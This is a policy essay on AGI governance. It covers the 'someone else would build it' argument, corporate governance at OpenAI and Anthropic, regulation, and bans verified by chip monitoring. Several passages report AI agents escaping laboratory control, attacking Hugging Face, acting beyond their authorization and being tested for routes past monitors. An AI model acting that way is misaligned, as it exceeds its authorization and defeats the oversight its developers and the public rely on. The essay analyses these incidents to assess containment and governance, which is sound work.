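| Risk added by the faster race | Total risk if the company joins | Expected deaths compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|
| **2 points** | 18% | 160 million fewer |
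| **4 points** | 20% | No change |
| **6 points** | 22% | 160 million more |

The limit of 4 points is the company's chance of winning multiplied by the difference in risk between the two projects. Once those are fixed, the answer depends on *s*, which nobody has measured.

The company may also be wrong about its own care, especially since its competitors probably think they are the careful ones. If its system would actually carry a 17% risk, the limit would fall from 4 points to 1.2. Amodei's race to the top could raise the limit instead. If the careless company copied enough safety practices to cut its risk from 20% to 18%, the limit would rise from 4 points to 5.2.

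Amodei's reason for slowing down is also a reason to worry about joining. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical levels could "greatly reduce the risk". If so, a company that speeds up AGI by joining adds risk, because it leaves less time for that work. For example, if each month of safety research lowers the risk by half a percentage point, bringing AGI forward by eight months would add 4 points, which would cancel the whole gain in the basic example.

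A company can also take part without trying to lead. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that the race to the top works from behind, though less well. In the example, a company that chose to stay behind might cut the careless company's risk by 1 point through its influence on safety and add half a point through competition. The total risk would be 19.5%, which is lower than if the company stayed out, and lower than if it led, provided leading adds 4 points or more.

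### One company and all of them

The example treats the other company's behavior as fixed, which is reasonable for a company deciding alone but not for all the companies deciding together. Each soldier in a firing squad may be able to say truthfully that if he refused to shoot, another man would, but the squad as a whole can't say this, because if they all refused, nobody would shoot. AI companies are in a similar position when each says that another would build AGI if it didn't. If they could agree to slow down until the risk was 5%, choosing between 18% and 20% would be a poor excuse for carrying on.

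Several of their leaders have suggested that they would accept such an agreement:

- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in, as the British peer Lord Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. In July he proposed a standards body, with a slowdown coordinated between the leading laboratories if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.
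- Amodei said at Davos that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident the two of them could work it out.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI responded to Amodei's September essay by agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.
- Elon Musk also backed the essay, but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

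Of these statements, only Hassabis's remark at Davos is clearly a conditional offer to support a pause. Amodei wants to slow down but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and his plan lets companies keep training. Musk's suggestion would not remove the danger inside the laboratories, where OpenAI's agents were when they escaped.

Still, if all four would rather go slower together, none of them can excuse the group's pace by pointing to the other three, so something else must be stopping them. One obstacle is competition law, because companies that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination need government support. Another obstacle is competition from China. In January he said foreign competition made slowing down impossible, but by November, as Mowshowitz summarizes him, he thought the United States was far enough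 ahead to take reasonable precautions. A short pause wouldn't use up that lead, though a long one might.

A longer pause would also need governments to agree. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. American companies can therefore truthfully say that they can't stop everyone on their own. The American and Chinese governments have much less of an excuse, because together they could stop most of the leading developers. If the two governments don't trust each other to keep an agreement, that is a reason to work on checking compliance rather than a reason not to ask for one.

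### What the argument allows

Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because laws and money shape what companies build. The first premise, that someone else would build AGI, is partly a prediction about the companies that rely on it. Each company builds because it expects the others to build, and by building it gives them the same reason.

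Amodei's strategy also assumes that rivals respond to what Anthropic does. There is some evidence for this. When Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But if a company's example can change its rivals' safety practices, it might also change how fast they build. Rivals may copy an easy precaution and ignore a pause that would set them back, so a company can consistently claim that its example influences rivals and that they would keep building if it stopped. But a company that makes both claims should at least find out what its rivals would do.

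For someone who judges by results, the argument that someone else would build it can justify one company taking part while no agreement exists and the company has good evidence that it is lowering the total risk. It doesn't justify going faster than lowering that risk requires. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader could spend those months on safety and still get there first.

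A company that justifies its work by the lack of an agreement to pause also has a duty to help bring one about. It risks nothing by saying it would welcome a pause that everyone joined if it expects others to refuse. A serious offer would name the companies that have to join, the work that would stop, how long the pause would last and who would check. A company could make that offer publicly, ask the government for permission under competition law and support a law that bound everyone, even if it lost its lead as a result.

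If others accepted a joint pause, the company would have to stop as well. If it kept training, it would gain from its rivals' restraint and make it harder for them to hold back. Glover distinguished this kind of unfairness from staying at home when one's party is certain to win an election. A person who stops pushing a car makes the others push harder, but a supporter who stays at home doesn't add to anyone else's work.

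None of this gives a company the consent of the people at risk. The developer of an unauthorised project might show that the risk would have been two in ten without the project, rather than one in ten with it. That could be enough for someone who counts only results, but the healthy twenty-year-old could still ask what the developer had done to get everyone to stop.

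## Whether the promised controls and bans can be relied on

Doubts about whether companies or governments can control AGI may also apply to a ban, because somebody has to find the people who break it and make them stop. An EU ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the EU's AI Office will share enforcement with national authorities. The same office supervises the most capable AI models that EU law allows. If it is too weak to do that, it may also be too weak to find banned models.

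A ban can still be easier to enforce than a set of safety rules, because an inspector who finds a forbidden training run doesn't have to judge whether it is safe. But the inspector has to find it first, and the government has to be willing to act.

### Companies that bind themselves

The best-known attempt to run an AI company for something other than profit failed within a week of being tested. In 2023 a nonprofit board with no duty to make money for investors controlled OpenAI. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

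This was an imperfect test of safety oversight, because a later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. But the board's legal right to dismiss Altman gave it little power once the staff could take the business elsewhere.

OpenAI has also loosened its limits on profit. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the rest going to the nonprofit. Its 2025 reorganization replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The company had also planned to take control away from the nonprofit, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit kept control at least partly because public officials could object.

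Anthropic's trust, which has no financial stake in the company, is about to face a harder test because Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth $1.75 trillion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but a majority of the board could.

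Whether the trust really controls a majority of the board depends on the seventh seat. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a version of an Associated Press story, the trust elects three directors by itself. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold most of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of a board committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders will probably control the committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, will sit on it. So if the founders and the trust disagreed about a dangerous model, the founders might be able to keep anyone likely to overrule them out of the deciding seat.

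The trust can also be dissolved if all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders agree. A single founder could therefore save it by refusing. But Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. The 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average, so a delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper. OpenAI's employees defeated their board when their whole company was worth about $86 billion, less than half the value of these employees' shares.

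Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives cautious directors some protection. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who thinks Twitter's directors would have had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they considered him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other things against the price. But they have wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit to the public, so the law gives reckless directors almost as much protection.

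Promises outside a company's charter are even easier to change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change means the company is least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic could defend the change by saying that someone else would build AGI anyway.

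On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a new promise that the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The company also warns investors in the prospectus that its safeguards may prove inadequate.

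Amodei describes a modest form of pacing. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), he compared AI progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200, and suggested driving at 90. That is far below the car's top speed but 50% faster than it used to go.

### Pauses and escapes in 2026

Companies have sometimes paused AI development when no law required it. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after another incident, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal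 tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and now keeps its most advanced models off the internet while it trains them. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents test its defenses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in nearly every service that still gave them limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it has repaired its software, tightened its network and improved its monitoring.

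In October Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for digital technology, said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and some independent testing organisations had lost control of AI agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop valuable work without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI couldn't have done so if a few days' delay were ruinous, so a company that says competition makes any pause impossible is exaggerating. But a company loses little by pausing for 11 days, and nobody knows what OpenAI would do if the repairs took a year and its nearest rival were three months behind.

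OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger had passed. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in its internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

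These incidents are a problem for plans like Bostrom's, in which developers reach AGI quickly and then keep it contained while they study it. The companies eventually contained the incidents, and OpenAI says its tests found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. That is reassuring about the agents it tested, but an AGI would probably be much better at finding a way out, and the companies have had trouble containing less capable systems.

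### What public rules can compel

Governments can force companies to act against their wishes, but existing rules on advanced AI mostly require them to disclose information.

| Rule | What officials can compel | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Documents, access to models for testing, and limits on sale in the EU | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
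| **California's frontier AI law** | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| **New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027** | Similar plans, and reports of incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| **White House accord** | Nothing | None |

The European Commission has the strongest powers of these. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. It normally starts by asking for documents. If the answers aren't good enough, it can test the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent its first requests in late August, and by October it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped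 agents.

But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The fines are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. A 3% fine would therefore be about $2 billion, roughly 0.1% of its stock market value. Losing access to European customers would hurt the company much more.

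The biggest gap is in the controls on what happens inside the laboratory. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen said a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. But keeping a system off the market doesn't stop anyone from building it. Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official agreed, but said it would apply if a model got out and affected the European market. On that reading, the Act would apply to an unreleased AGI only after the company had lost control of it.

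The American state laws are weaker. California's law requires large developers to say how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any, so independent audits remain optional. A $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. These laws are still useful because companies can't legally hide incidents they have to report. Lawmakers need that information to respond to dangers, but it only helps if someone has the power to act on it.

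Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord in September. They agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. If an auditor decided that a training run was too dangerous, the company could continue it anyway.

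The accord now at least has some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force. That would be a large improvement, provided the law allowed someone to stop a project as well as inspect it.

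### Biological weapons

Bans also have a mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then secretly expanded its own program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was not until 1992 that President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military was responsible.

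The treaty had no inspectors, so other governments had to rely on intelligence reports and defectors. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the program who moved to the United States in 1992, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact given up its biological weapons before the treaty, but without inspections it had no good way to prove this. American and Chinese officials could easily suspect each other similarly under a ban on AGI.

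The same equipment can also serve both permitted and banned work. A laboratory that makes vaccines needs much the same equipment as one that makes biological weapons, and a data center that trains a medical model could also train a forbidden one. The largest AI data centers are much easier to find than a weapons laboratory, though, because some of them use as much electricity as a city. But a country would have more to gain from cheating on an AGI ban than on a biological weapons ban. Biological weapons are hard to aim and dangerous to the army that uses them, while AGI could make a country richer and strengthen its armed forces.

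Most countries have never had a biological weapons program, so the Biological Weapons Convention arguably did some good even though the Soviet Union violated it. A ban on superintelligence has less room for failure because, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a single successful violation could kill everyone, even if every other country complied.

### Human cloning

The restraint on cloning people has lasted much better. In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban. Even so, nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. Lazar and Pascal cite this as proof that societies can hold a technology back.

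Human cloning shows that a technology can be held back, but it was a fairly easy case. Few people wanted a cloned child, and the procedure was likely to harm the baby. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. A scientist who tried it on people would have risked prison or disgrace for very little reward. AI companies have large revenues and hundreds of millions of users, so people would have much stronger reasons to break a ban on AGI.

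A profession can also help restrain its own members. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. AI researchers have no similar agreement about AGI, and many of the most respected ones work for companies that are trying to build it. The court also punished He Jiankui only after the twins had been born. If someone built an AGI that escaped human control, it might be too late to punish anyone.

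### Checking how much computing power people use

A ban on AGI could do better than the Biological Weapons Convention if inspectors could check that countries were obeying it. Under most proposals, they would do this by monitoring the specialized chips that developers need for large training runs. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests that each chip occasionally save a record of the model it is working on. Developers would keep a log of each training run, and inspectors would compare the log with the records from a random sample of chips.

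Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a share *f* of the chips is doing forbidden work and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For example, if a country secretly used 1% of its 100,000 registered chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of catching it.

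The calculation fails if the country keeps its forbidden chips in a building the inspectors don't know about. Governments would therefore need to track chips from the factory onwards. This is easier because very few companies can make the most advanced chips, but millions of chips are already in use, and smugglers have moved some across borders despite American export controls.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend several independent verification methods, so that a country would have to defeat all of them to cheat. These include security features inside AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and protection for employees who report violations. They think countries could eventually check compliance this way, but warn that many of the tools don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

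Better software makes a limit on computing power harder to maintain every year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, the same performance would take one sixty-fourth of the computing power. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would then have to fall to about 1.6 × 10²³ to forbid the same abilities, and many more people could reach that amount. Banning research as well would slow this down, but inspectors would find it much harder to stop people from developing new ideas than to count chips.

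All of this helps supporters of controlled development as well as supporters of a ban. MacAskill's international project would also have to find out whether anyone was training a large model without permission. A government needs to be able to detect secret training runs to enforce either a license requirement or a ban.

### When a control or a ban fails

Supporters of better governance can reply that nobody has tried the arrangements they want. OpenAI's old board had no support from the law, the accord is voluntary, and MacAskill's treaty is only a draft. This is a fair answer to the claim that governance could never make building AGI acceptable, but it doesn't make building AGI acceptable now. The existing controls depend heavily on companies choosing to stop, and the companies can rewrite many of their promises. That might be tolerable if the project's risk really were one in a million,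 but at a risk of one in ten, people would be trusting their lives to those promises.

A ban on AGI backed by the United States and China would probably stop most private companies, because they need investors, customers and huge data centers. It would be much less reliable against a determined government, particularly after a decade of better software. If a ban had a 5% chance of failing each year, it would more likely than not fail within fourteen years, though it would last about twenty on average. Someone who wants time for safety research might welcome that delay, but someone who thinks nobody should ever build AGI would consider the ban a failure.

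If supervision fails, the developer may already have an AGI, or be close to one, with the best chips and staff in the world. Someone who breaks a ban would probably have fewer chips and experts, so the danger might arrive later. But they might also be less careful than the companies that obeyed, and they couldn't ask outside researchers for help without revealing the project. Outsiders might first learn of it from an accident, as they did in Sverdlovsk.
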